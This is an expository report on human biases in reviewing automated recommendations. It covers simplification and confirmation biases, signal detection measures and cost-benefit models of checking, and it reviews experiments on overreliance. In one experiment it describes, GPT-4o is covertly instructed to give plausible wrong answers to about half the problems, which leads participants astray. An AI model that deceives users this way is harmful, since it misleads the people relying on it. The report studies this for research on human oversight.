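# Simplification and verification biases in human judgement of automated recommendations

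## The two kinds of bias and the task of judging a recommendation

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a recommendation, a score or an answer and leaves the decision to that person. Radiologists read scans that a program has already marked, judges see computed risk scores, and moderators review posts that software has labelled as hate speech. The organisations that install these systems usually rely on the person to notice when the system is wrong, but two kinds of systematic error make this harder. Simplification biases come from reducing mental effort, for example by using only part of the evidence. Verification biases come from seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that support a belief the person already holds.

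A small office task shows how each bias can arise. In an experiment on company emissions reports, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025, *Bias in the Loop*) showed people a table with a line above it: "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" Scope 3 covers a company's indirect emissions, such as those from commuting and business travel, while Scope 1 covers its own operations and Scope 2 the electricity it buys. To answer properly, a reviewer has to find the figure in the 2020 column and the Scope 3 row, then check that it covers the whole company and is in tonnes.

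A reviewer who wants to be done can click "Correct" without reading the table at all. Another may read it, but with the number 533 in mind, and stop on finding it. That proves little, because some of the wrong suggestions in the experiment were figures that did stand in the table, under a different year or scope. Both reviewers leave the same trace, and a researcher who sees only the click cannot tell which of them made it. (Belief can also push the other way: a reviewer who thinks poorly of AI may go through the table looking for a fault and persuade themselves that they have found one.)

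### Accepting and rejecting

From here on, checking means comparing a recommendation with evidence that does not come from the system, such as the emissions table. Reading the system's own explanation of its answer does not count, because the explanation can repeat a mistake in the answer. The person then accepts or rejects the recommendation, which is either right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

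| | Recommendation is right | Recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts it** | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| **Person rejects it** | Underreliance | Error caught |

Overreliance is accepting wrong recommendations, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. Beck and colleagues call these "undercorrection" and "overcorrection". In many jobs, a person who catches an error must also correct it, and someone who rejects a wrong figure may replace it with another wrong one.

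Beck and colleagues measure the two kinds of error separately. They divide the wrong suggestions a person accepted by all the wrong suggestions that person saw, and the right suggestions the person rejected by all the right ones. Accuracy, the share of all suggestions handled correctly, combines the two kinds of error. Suppose a system is right in 90 cases out of 100. Someone who accepts everything has an accuracy of 90% but catches none of the ten errors. Someone who catches eight of the ten but also rejects nine of the 90 good recommendations has an accuracy of 89%. The second person scores slightly lower, although catching those eight errors may be the main reason a hospital or court has a person review the recommendations.

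Automation bias means giving an automated recommendation more weight than it deserves relative to other evidence. The term describes how someone weighs evidence, whereas overreliance describes an outcome. A single wrong acceptance therefore does not establish automation bias, because the evidence may have been misleading and a careful person would then have accepted too. A pattern of errors suggests bias if people accept wrong recommendations more often than the available evidence warrants, or more often than they would make the same mistake unaided.

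Automation researchers also distinguish two kinds of mistake by what the system did. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a doctor prescribes a wrong dose that a program proposed. An omission error is missing a problem that the system did not flag, as when a program gives no warning that two drugs clash and the doctor does not notice either. Commission errors belong in the overreliance cell of the table. Omission errors fit there less neatly because the system made no explicit recommendation, though one can treat its silence as a recommendation to carry on.

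An evidence threshold is how much evidence someone requires before reaching a given verdict, and it can differ between the two verdicts. The reviewer who accepts 533 after a glance, but would want to see a clearly conflicting figure before rejecting it, has a low threshold for "correct" and a high one for "incorrect". Either laziness or faith in the system could produce that difference.

### Oreg and Bayazit's taxonomy

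The names of the two families come from personality psychology. In *Prone to Bias*, Oreg and Bayazit (2009) sought to connect types of bias with types of people. They proposed that biases arise as people try to satisfy basic motivations, and that three kinds of motivation lie behind many of the biases in the literature. They called the corresponding classes verification, simplification and regulation biases. To explain why some people are more prone to a given bias than others, they pointed to core self-evaluations (roughly, how highly people rate their own worth and competence), approach or avoidance temperament, and cognitive ability and style.

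People simplify to make a judgement manageable. Ceschi, Costantini and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensions of decision-making*, describe simplification biases as the result of replacing an analysis with a more accessible shortcut. Hofmann (2023), in *Biases in bioethics*, gives the example of making a decision from selected and limited evidence. Cognitive ability is the trait that matters most for these biases. Ceschi and colleagues cite studies in which people with high scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, were much less likely to commit some of these errors.

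Verification biases arise from the motive to keep a consistent picture of things and a sense of control. Ceschi and colleagues define them broadly as distortions, flattering or unflattering, in how people perceive themselves and the world. They include unrealistic optimism and the belief that one is better than average. The related trait is self-evaluation, and people with high self-esteem show more self-serving bias than people with low self-esteem.

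Regulation biases involve approaching pleasure and avoiding pain, and the corresponding trait is temperament. An example is the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one already owns. These biases are not considered further here because they concern how people respond to gains, losses and regrets after interpreting a situation, and catching a system's mistake depends on the interpretation. Oreg and Bayazit did link interpretation to response, arguing that biased interpretations of events contribute to biased choices.

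Studies disagree on how well the three classes hold up when measured. Watts, Medeiros and colleagues (2020), in *Decision biases in the context of ethics*, built a questionnaire on people's attitudes to ethical decisions and found that the answers fell into the three classes, first in one sample and then in a second, independent one. Ceschi and colleagues gave 289 Italian students 17 reasoning tasks and found a different grouping. The simplification errors largely stayed together, but verification and regulation biases merged into a single dimension, with optimism at one end and sensitivity to loss at the other. Their three dimensions together accounted for only about a third of the variation in scores. The tasks are the better guide to what people do, because a questionnaire can only record how people describe themselves. The task results give some support to treating simplification as a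 separate class, and rather less to treating verification as sharply distinct.

Three well-known biases recur in research on decision-support systems, and not all of them clearly fit this scheme.

Base-rate neglect means judging a single case without considering how common such cases are. For example, a reviewer may know that one suggestion in five is wrong but forget this whenever a suggestion looks plausible. This bias is easy to classify, since both Ceschi and colleagues and Hofmann list it under simplification.

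Anchoring is staying too close to the first value or answer one has seen. When Ceschi and colleagues compared six classifications of biases, they found no place for anchoring in Oreg and Bayazit's, and in their own data it formed a separate dimension. Treating it as a simplification bias is therefore an interpretation, though a reasonable one. On a common account, people start from the anchor, adjust away from it, and stop too soon. Ceschi and colleagues also mention evidence that anchoring weakens as cognitive ability rises, which is consistent with treating it as a simplification bias. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) apply the adjustment account to AI advice. They measure anchoring by the probability that a person's answer agrees with the system's, and they expect people to adjust more when they have more time, provided that they know enough to give a different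 answer. But people may also agree with a system because it is right, or because they looked for support for its answer and found some.

Confirmation bias belongs with the verification biases. Hofmann lists it separately from the three classes but describes it as related to self-serving bias, which he puts under verification. The history of the two names explains why confirmation bias closely fits the definition used here.

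### Three meanings of "verification bias"

In Oreg and Bayazit's taxonomy, "verification bias" covers a wide range of distortions, many of them about the self. An older use of the term comes from experiments on reasoning. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason gave people the triplet 2-4-6 and asked them to discover the rule it followed by proposing other triplets. After each one, the experimenter told them whether it obeyed the rule. Nickerson's review *Confirmation Bias* (1998) reports that people typically guessed something like "successive even numbers", then proposed more successive even numbers, and were told each time that the triplet obeyed the rule. But the rule was any ascending sequence, so only a triplet that broke their guess, such as 11-12-19, could have shown them that the guess was too narrow. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Confirmation bias*, Wason interpreted this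 as a preference for confirming over falsifying, and called it "confirmation bias" or "verification bias".

The third meaning is statistical and doesn't concern anyone's beliefs. In studies of diagnostic tests, doctors often send patients with a positive result for a definitive examination but skip it for many of those with a negative one. Cases the test missed then go uncounted, and the test looks better at finding disease than it is. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. The same thing can happen when an organisation checks only a non-random selection of a system's recommendations. This is called partial checking here.

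From here on, "verification bias" means seeking or interpreting evidence so that it supports a belief already held. The belief may be about the case ("this patient has pneumonia") or about the system ("it is usually right"). This definition narrows the taxonomy's sense to the handling of evidence. It is very close to Nickerson's definition of confirmation bias as "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence".

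Nickerson separates a motivated form of confirmation bias, in which people defend a belief they want to keep, from an unmotivated one, in which they have nothing at stake. The distinction matters for decision-support systems. A doctor who has already told a patient the diagnosis has a reason to defend it. Someone checking a stranger's emissions table has no stake in whether the answer is 533, but the suggestion can still determine what they look for.

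The error in the unmotivated form can be described in terms of probability. Let H be the hypothesis that the suggestion is right and D an observation. The strength of D as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, P(D | H) / P(D | not H), which compares how probable the observation is if the suggestion is right with how probable it is if the suggestion is wrong. An observation with a ratio near 1 is weak evidence. Suppose that a right figure always appears somewhere in the table, and that three in four wrong figures do too. Then seeing 533 in the table has a ratio of 1 to 0.75, and a reviewer who started at even odds should end up only about 57% sure that the suggestion is right. Checking the exact cell for Scope 3 in 2020 is a far stronger test, because a figure taken from the wrong year or row will seldom match it. Nickerson cites several studies in which people considered only the numerator,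 asking whether the evidence fitted the hypothesis but not whether it would have fitted the alternative equally well.

### Assigning a result to a family

The boundary between the two families is also unclear here, because thinking about one hypothesis takes less work than thinking about two. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth-Marom argued in 1983 that much of what psychologists had called confirmation bias comes from considering only one hypothesis. If they are right, some apparent verification bias is simplification. But in a study that Nickerson reviews, people who had given reasons only for their own view could produce reasons against it when asked. Other researchers concluded that the obstacle was motivation rather than ability. This does not quite settle the question, because wanting to avoid effort is also a motive.

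In 1962, N. E. Wetherick raised a similar objection to Wason's experiment, pointing out that a triplet does not reveal why a person chose it. One participant may propose 3-5-7 to support "numbers increasing by two". Another may propose it to rule out "ascending even numbers", in which case the experimenter's "yes" refutes that hypothesis. The click on "Correct" beside the emissions table is ambiguous in the same way.

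Oreg and Bayazit did not design their taxonomy for decision-support systems, and few experiments on such systems use its labels. Most researchers write of automation bias, anchoring or confirmation bias, or borrow a framework from other research. Beck and colleagues took theirs from research on how people check the coding of survey answers. Its four principles are that people try to spare mental effort, that they rely on rules of thumb, that their liking for a source can override their reasoning, and that they expect a system to behave logically rather than at random. The first two look like simplification and the last two more like verification, though Beck and colleagues did not sort them this way. They also did not derive a test from the fourth principle, because they could not observe whether a participant was assuming a logical pattern.

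Classifying a result as simplification or verification bias is therefore an interpretation, and some experiments support it better than others. If researchers vary how hard the evidence is to reach and errors rise and fall with the effort required, simplification is the more natural explanation. If the effort stays the same and the errors match what people already believed, verification is the more natural one. Many experiments vary neither effort nor prior beliefs, so another reader could reasonably classify their results differently.

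## Theory: when checking is worthwhile and how it goes wrong

Judging whether a reviewer checked too little, or believed a recommendation too readily, requires a standard for how much checking and belief the case warranted. Three short calculations provide it. The first weighs the time and effort of a check against its benefit, the second shows how much a belief should change as evidence comes in, and the third separates a person's ability to spot errors from their readiness to report them.

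### What a check is worth

Checking takes time and effort, so it makes sense only when it can be expected to save more than it costs. Let q be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, r the chance that a check reveals the mistake if there is one, L the loss from acting on a wrong recommendation, and k the cost of the check. Checking pays when

q · r · L > k

Suppose r is 0.6, L is 50 and k is 2, with L and k in the same unit. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, a check saves 0.10 × 0.6 × 50 = 3 on average, which is more than k, so the check is worth making. If one in fifty is wrong, a check saves only 0.6 on average and is not worth making. Checking breaks even when q = k / (r · L), which here is one wrong recommendation in fifteen.

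The rule assumes that checking never does harm. If checking led the person to reject 2% of the correct recommendations, at a loss of 50 each time, the saving at q = 0.10 would fall from 3 to 2.1, and the check would barely be worthwhile.

People differ in k, the effort that checking takes. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (2026) models a platform that recommends a premium product to shoppers. Shoppers who can investigate the product easily do so, while the others accept the recommendation without checking, provided that this is better than rejecting it. So of two people who trust the system equally, one may check and the other may not.

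The value of r depends on the amount of material. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers a document that is equally likely to contain two false claims or none. A reader who checks some of the claims and finds nothing wrong must have checked 5 out of 10, or 40 out of 80, to be at least 80% sure that the whole document is sound. To be at least 90% sure, the reader must have checked 7 out of 10, or 53 out of 80. If the document does contain two false claims, five checks catch at least one of them 78% of the time when there are 10 claims, but only about 12% of the time when there are 80. A reader who always checks five claims is therefore much less thorough with longer documents than they feel.

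As for q, what governs behaviour is the person's estimate of it. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, proposes a formula for how that estimate changes. His paper offers theory and simulations, without data from people. If someone was told that a system has reliability ρ₀, and has since seen n verdicts of which m proved right, their perceived reliability is

(κ · ρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

where κ is the number of verdicts that the original statement counts for. Trattner assumes that people check less as perceived reliability and the effort of checking rise, and more if they are confident in their own ability to evaluate evidence.

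Suppose a user is told, truthfully, that a system is right 90% of the time, and gives that statement as much weight as 20 observed verdicts. After eleven right verdicts in a row, the user's estimate of q falls from 10% to about 6.5%. With the figures above, a check now seems to save 1.9 but uses 2, so the user stops checking. Nearly a third of users would see such a run at the start (0.9 to the power of 11 is 0.31). They would give up worthwhile checks because their sample was small, even though their reasoning was otherwise sound.

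In Trattner's setting this can correct itself, because an independent explanation after every case shows whether the verdict was right. Many jobs provide no such explanation, so a person who stops checking also stops finding out about errors. Trattner adds a slower harm that the rule for a single case leaves out. He assumes that people learn to judge for themselves mainly by checking, so they lose practice each time they skip a check.

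The reviewer bears k, in time and tedium, while L usually falls on a patient, a defendant or the employer. If the reviewer feels only a tenth of the loss, L is 5 to them and the check is worth 0.3, so skipping it is better for the reviewer but worse for everyone else.

### How far confirming evidence should move a belief

Suppose now that a system is right 75% of the time, and that a reader searches the source document for a passage that supports its answer. Documents often contain something that seems to fit a wrong answer too, so say that a supporting passage turns up with probability 0.9 if the answer is right and 0.6 if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the answer is right, once the reader has found a passage, is

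(0.75 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6) ≈ 0.82

The search justifies only a small increase in the reader's confidence, from 75% to 82%, because the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Someone who has never asked how often wrong answers come with supporting passages may treat the passage as four times as likely if the answer is right, which would raise the odds from 3:1 to 12:1, or about 92%.

Finding nothing is the more informative result. It has probability 0.1 if the answer is right and 0.4 if it is wrong, so belief should fall from 75% to 43%. A reader bent on confirming may dismiss this result ("it must be in there somewhere") and stay at 75%. A reader who follows Bayes' rule ends at 82% or 43%, with an average over many searches of 75%, the same as the starting belief. A confirming reader with both habits ends at 92% or 75%, with an average of 89%, and so can expect to become more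 confident even before opening the document.

This overconfidence then affects the decision to check. Suppose both readers find a second passage, independent of the first, and ask whether a fuller check is worthwhile at the costs given earlier. The Bayesian reader is 87% confident and should continue, since the check would save 3.9. The other reader is 98% confident, calculates that it would save 0.6, and stops. To an observer, the second reader would appear to be saving effort, and could defend the decision with correct arithmetic, but the error came earlier, in how they read the passages.

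### Spotting errors and being willing to report them

Signal detection theory describes how people decide whether something is present, such as a tumour on a scan or an enemy aircraft on a radar screen. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair outputs, where the thing to detect is an error by the system. A hit is flagging a wrong recommendation. A miss is failing to flag a wrong recommendation, which is overreliance, and a false alarm is flagging a right one, which is underreliance.

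From the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F one can compute two numbers:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Sensitivity, d', measures how well the person tells wrong recommendations from right ones. The threshold, c, measures how much evidence they need before flagging a mistake, so a higher c means they are more reluctant to flag one.

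A reviewer with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a d' of 1.68 and a c of 0. Another, with 50% hits and 4.6% false alarms, has the same d' and a c of 0.84. The second reviewer can spot errors just as well but lets through far more of them because of a higher threshold for flagging one, so training in spotting errors would not address the problem. Benk and Miller (2026) used the same two formulas in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* and found that recommendations had shifted people's thresholds while their accuracy stayed the same.

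Which threshold is best? According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the answer follows from how common the signal is, how sensitive the observer is, and how the costs and benefits compare. The usual formula gives

c = (1 / d') · ln [ ((1 − q) / q) · (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

The best c is 1.31 when q = 0.10, d' = 1.68 and the two mistakes are equally bad. The table shows the results of applying three thresholds to 100 recommendations, ten of which are wrong.

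| Threshold c | Errors missed (of 10) | Right ones flagged (of 90) | Total mistakes | Total cost if a miss costs nine times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 18 | 20 | 36 |
| 0.84 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 49 |
| 1.31 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 63 |

(The first three columns of counts are rounded to whole cases, but the last is not calculated from the rounded figures.) A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should let about seven of the ten errors pass. A reviewer who thinks a missed error is nine times as bad as a needless query should set a threshold of 0 and accept the false alarms. The same behaviour can therefore be good or bad depending on how serious each kind of mistake is, which an experimenter may never have told the participants.

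People adjust their thresholds in roughly this way. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that annotators missed a larger share of targets and raised fewer false alarms when targets were rarer. In one study, they missed more than half of the targets at a prevalence of 10%. Pooling several people's judgements did not help there, because they were all biased in the same direction.

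The system's output is also evidence about how likely a signal is. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) works out the best response of a person aided by an alarm. That person should be more willing to report a signal after an alert, and less willing after silence, than when working alone. Good reasoning therefore requires some shift in the person's threshold for reporting a signal, and automation bias begins where that shift is larger than the system's reliability justifies.

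The values of d' and c describe the pattern of a person's errors well but don't identify their cause, because they match the two families of bias only partly. Skimming can lower d', and faith in the system can raise c. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between whether the relevant cues are available and noticed and how people interpret them, and it lists prior beliefs and the perceived downsides of intervening among the influences on interpretation. But a person who looks only for supporting passages also collects poorer evidence, which lowers d', and a person who can't be bothered to write up an objection has a high c purely for convenience.

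### Two accounts of belief-consistent processing

People may treat a weak passage as strong because it fits what they already believe. Oeberst and Imhoff (2023) argue in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research* that many biases with separate names all consist of a prior belief and a tendency to process information in line with it. This tendency can act at any stage. People look for what they would expect to see if the belief were true, take ambiguous material as support, and find fault with contrary evidence or dismiss it as an exception.

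The recipe also covers the unmotivated form of confirmation bias. In a 1978 study by Mark Snyder and William Swann, participants had to test whether another person was, for example, an extravert. Although they had not come up with the hypothesis themselves, it guided how they handled information, and they tended to confirm it. A recommendation on a screen could plausibly influence people in the same way.

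Oeberst and Imhoff distinguish this from Bayesian updating. Under Bayes' rule, two people may start from different beliefs, but a given passage has the same likelihood ratio for both. On their account, the starting belief changes how a person reads the passage, which explains the difference between the 1.5 and the 4 in the example above.

*Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) describes a judgement as a network in which each piece of evidence, belief or feeling is a node with some level of activation. Links are positive between nodes that are consistent and negative between nodes that conflict. Activation spreads along these links until the network settles into a coherent state, with one conclusion and its supporting evidence strongly activated and the rival conclusion weakly activated. Activation spreads in both directions, so an emerging conclusion also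 changes how the person weighs the evidence that produced it. In the emissions table from the opening example, the suggestion "533" and the sight of 533 in a neighbouring row would strengthen each other, and the reviewer's doubt about the row label would fade.

Simon and Read acknowledge that their account overlaps a good deal with Oeberst and Imhoff's, but they object that the latter leaves out motives and emotions, considers only one belief and one incoming piece of information at a time, and offers no mechanism. Oeberst and Imhoff also use confirmation bias to explain the other biases, whereas Simon and Read treat it as one of the biases to be explained.

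The network account has the advantage of making riskier predictions. It predicts that early information will weigh more than late information, that the distortion will grow once a person commits to a final decision, and that it will spread to matters with no logical connection to the question. The first prediction matters most for decision support, because it implies that a recommendation does more damage when it comes before the evidence. However, Simon and Read have fitted their model to only a few data sets, namely a classic 1979 study of opinions on the death penalty and their own experiments. They also accept the published findings on bias without re-examining them. The simpler recipe is often enough for the narrower purpose of predicting what a checker will do with a supporting passage.

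### A test to tell the families apart

Extra work affects people differently depending on whether they want to save effort or confirm a belief, which suggests a test for telling the two motives apart. The test is inferred from the theories, and no one has established it as a diagnostic.

Errors that decrease when the evidence is easier to reach suggest simplification. These errors should also decrease when people get more time or a reward for accuracy, because both make checking more worthwhile. If an error comes from confirmation, extra work may not reduce it and may even make it worse, because the person spends that work collecting more support. A telltale sign of confirmation is that the person searches longer and grows more confident in a wrong answer.

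Two accounts of belief-consistent processing suggest that more deliberation does not by itself reduce bias. Oeberst and Imhoff argue that the direction of deliberation matters rather than its amount, and cite evidence that more deliberation can increase bias. They report that having people look for arguments against their current view has worked against several biases. Simon and Read predict that coherence will strengthen with the amount and intensity of thought. They list studies in which biased reasoning persisted despite feedback and payment for avoiding it. They also point out that many of the biases in their own field appeared while people were deliberating, which makes those biases hard to attribute to a failure to think.

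The test has weak points, some of them serious:

- Rising confidence in a wrong answer can be reasonable. The Bayesian reader above goes from 75% to 87% after two supporting passages, whether or not the answer is right. Confirmation is the likelier cause only if confidence rises by more than the evidence warrants, or by more than it does in people who search without having seen the recommendation.
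- A reward that fails to reduce an error does not prove confirmation. The person may lack the knowledge to recognise the mistake (a low r), or the reward may be too small to cover k.
- More time can also weaken a confirmation error. Simon and Read allow that too little thought may leave a person stuck on a superficial view because they never explored the considerations against it.
- Looking for counterarguments reduces anchoring too, according to studies that Oeberst and Imhoff cite. Since anchoring counts here as a simplification bias, this remedy does not sort the families cleanly.

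An experiment that varies both the effort of checking and the direction of the search is therefore more useful than one that varies either alone.

### Are the shortcuts irrational?

The first calculation raises an objection to much of the discussion of bias. If checking a recommendation costs more than it saves, a person who accepts it without checking is behaving sensibly, even though they will sometimes be wrong, and checking is the mistake. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tests seven AI models as decision-makers, and in 32 of 74 scenarios the best policy was to forgo a check. In one of these, a check cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models ran it.

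Deferring can also be right because one's own judgement may be no better. In *Bias in human judgement under uncertainty?*, Ayton and Pascoe (1995) recall that in about twenty studies reviewed by the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, simple statistical formulas predicted as well as clinicians or better. Doctors may think it safer to overrule such a formula, but on that record it is not.

A second defence is that some shortcuts work well. *Clarifying the muddle* (Amoretti and Lalumera, 2026) divides medical biases into those that reliably lead to the truth in a suitable environment, those that are less accurate but useful when time is short, and those with no benefit. In one example, a doctor must decide whether a patient belongs in the coronary care unit. The doctor first checks the electrocardiogram for an anomaly that suggests a heart attack and admits the patient if it is there. If it is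 not, the doctor asks about chest pain and then considers five other predictors. At each step the doctor is looking to confirm a heart attack, and the procedure is quick and accurate.

The example is a good defence of shortcuts but a weaker defence of confirmation bias. Amoretti and Lalumera use "confirmation bias" for any search that begins with confirming signs, and say that it need not involve ignoring contrary ones. Verification bias, as this report uses the term, involves slanted search or interpretation, so much of what they defend would not qualify.

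The third objection is that experimenters create the bias through the tasks they choose. Ayton and Pascoe describe a once popular task with two bags of poker chips, one with 70 red and 30 blue and the other with the colours reversed. The experimenter drew chips from one bag, and participants said how sure they were which bag it was. They adjusted their confidence less than Bayes' rule required, which researchers called conservatism. But when the bags were nearly identical, with a 49 to 51 split, people could adjust their confidence too much. The size of the effect also depended on whether they saw the chips one at a time or all together. The bias looks more like a product of the task than a flaw of the mind, because it can reverse when the bags change.

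The same complaint applies to studies of automation. A participant who accepts a planted wrong answer after seeing forty right ones has a low estimate of q, but the experimenter's own design justified that estimate. In aviation this behaviour is usually called "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes a passage from 2000 in which Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki object that the word implies the operator is at fault for failing to detect signals.

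We can test for complacency by working out how much monitoring would have been best and comparing that with what people did. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The best pattern of monitoring was the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less well than they could have. So at least some of what is called complacency still counts as a failing when judged by a fair standard. The poker-chip research found something similar. Once the first draws had favoured one bag, people tended not to lower their confidence in it when later draws favoured the other, even though they had been told all the probabilities and had no stake in either bag.

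Even a checker who reasons faultlessly can make worse decisions with AI, which also weakens the objection. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a decision-maker who follows Bayes' rule exactly and buys more information only when it is worth the price. In its example, a patient is low-risk (probability 0.3), has a condition that makes treatment harmful (0.6) or is severely ill (0.1), and treatment is worth 1, −3 and 3 respectively. Without AI, the doctor pays for tests and makes decisions worth 0.364 on average, before testing costs. If an AI system identifies the severe cases perfectly, the doctor treats those patients and sends everyone else home untested, because treatment is twice as likely to harm the remaining patients as to help them and further tests are no longer worth their cost. The average value of the decisions falls by about 17.6%, to 0.300. The doctor is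 still better off, having saved 0.244 in testing costs, but the low-risk patients, who would have benefited from treatment, go without it.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of information costs, this cannot happen when the world has only two possible states. So if people in a yes-or-no task know how reliable the system is and want to be accurate, yet do worse with its advice than without it, a rational wish to save effort cannot fully explain the result. A rise in one kind of error would not show this, because Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, found in a similar model that accurate machine input always improves a rational person's overall accuracy but can still make some errors more frequent.

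## Laboratory experiments on saving effort

If people accept wrong recommendations to spare themselves work, their errors should change when an experimenter changes the amount of work. Beck and colleagues tested this with the emissions task from the opening example by making one of the two answers take more work than the other.

### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

Beck and colleagues randomly assigned 2,784 participants to eight conditions that combined three factors. About half of the participants only had to click "Incorrect" to reject a figure, while the rest also had to type in the right one. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, and some participants could win a £0.75 bonus if their accuracy put them in the top 10%. The researchers wrote the suggestions by hand instead of using an AI model, so that they could control where the errors fell.

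Everyone saw ten tables, but only the last seven count towards the results, because the first three were part of the treatment. Four of those seven tables contained a wrong suggestion and three a right one. Undercorrection (overreliance) is therefore a share of the four wrong suggestions, and overcorrection (underreliance) is a share of the three right ones. Accepting all seven suggestions would give an accuracy of 43%, and rejecting all seven would give 57%.

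Participants who had to supply the right value rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more of the wrong ones, as expected of people saving effort, but this was outweighed by their rejecting fewer of the right ones. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it (p = 0.028), or about one more correct verdict for every seven people. When Beck and colleagues used a regression to control for participants' sex, ethnicity, age, attitude to AI and time on the task, the requirement still reduced corrections, but accuracy no longer differed.

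They state the result more strongly in their abstract than in their results section. In the abstract, they write that requiring corrections "reduced human engagement and increased the tendency to accept incorrect suggestions", but in the results section they report "a weak tendency" to underreport errors. The requirement did not make the reviews less accurate, since some of the corrections it discouraged would have been wrong, but someone who read only the abstract would expect it to have made the reviews worse.

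In signal detection terms, people who make fewer correct and false rejections have raised their threshold for flagging an error. The extra work in this experiment came after the check, so participants seem to have saved effort on reporting errors, and perhaps not on looking for them. The drop in false rejections could have an explanation other than laziness, because a person who must type in the right value has to find it, and may discover that the suggestion was right. But this would not explain why more wrong figures got through. Saving effort is the natural interpretation of that increase, and random assignment makes it fairly secure, though the effect is small.

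Inattention may have produced some of the two-point gain in accuracy. In the table for the company BlackBerry, the suggestion was right, but only 21% of participants accepted it, because judging it required knowing the difference between two ways of calculating Scope 2 emissions. Anyone who clicked "Correct" just to avoid typing got this table right.

### Errors that more effort would not catch

How often participants caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of figures with a slip such as two confused digits, about 77% of those that the table listed under a different year or scope, and only 31% of those that broke a rule for what counts as a valid value.

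The gap between 82% and 77% would make sense if some people look for the suggested number and stop when they find it. A figure with swapped digits appears nowhere in the table, so their search fails and they notice the error. But people may stop at the first match either to save effort or to confirm the suggestion, and the separating test can't distinguish the two here because nobody varied the direction of the search. The 31% is easier to explain because many participants evidently did not understand how to apply the rules, even though these were at the bottom of every screen. A check therefore had little chance of revealing the mistake (a low r, in the notation used earlier).

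This also helps to explain why the bonus had no meaningful effect, since more motivation is of little use to someone who can't recognise the error. Beck and colleagues suggest this too, and add that the prize may have been too small or have seemed out of reach. Only one participant in ten could win £0.75, so the average participant could expect 7.5 pence, on top of a fixed payment of £1.95. The failure of such a small reward is weak evidence against the idea that participants were saving effort.

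The early errors made no difference either. People who had just seen three wrong suggestions treated the next seven much like people who had seen three right ones. If they had been updating their estimate of the system's reliability, the first group would probably have become more suspicious. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants either arrived with firm beliefs about AI that three tables could not change, or judged every table afresh. Only the first would be a bias, namely a verification bias. Many participants may also have missed some of the early errors, in which case those errors could not have reduced their trust.

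Time was a poor measure of effort in these data. Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds), and total task time barely correlated with accuracy. When Beck and colleagues split participants into four groups by speed and controlled for other factors, slower participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct suggestions.

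The experiment compared ways of arranging the review, but it had no group that worked without suggestions. So it can't show that the suggestions made anyone worse at reading tables, which a finding of automation bias would require.

### An assistant that people may choose to ask

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did include such a group. They ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people, using problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

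Participants solved seven problems. Those with access to AI could open a chat window next to each problem and ask OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to about half of the problems and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short justification each time.

In the first experiment, participants consulted the assistant on a little over half of the problems. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. The table shows the effect on accuracy and the results of the third experiment. It counts all problems for which the assistant was available, including those where participants did not consult it.

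| Share of problems solved | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where a person hands over part of the work but keeps thinking about the result. To measure the two, they looked at cases where someone consulted the assistant and it gave a wrong answer. They counted a case as surrender if the person adopted that answer (73.2%) and as offloading if the person overrode it and solved the problem (19.7%). In the other 7.1%, people rejected the assistant's answer but gave a wrong answer of their own.

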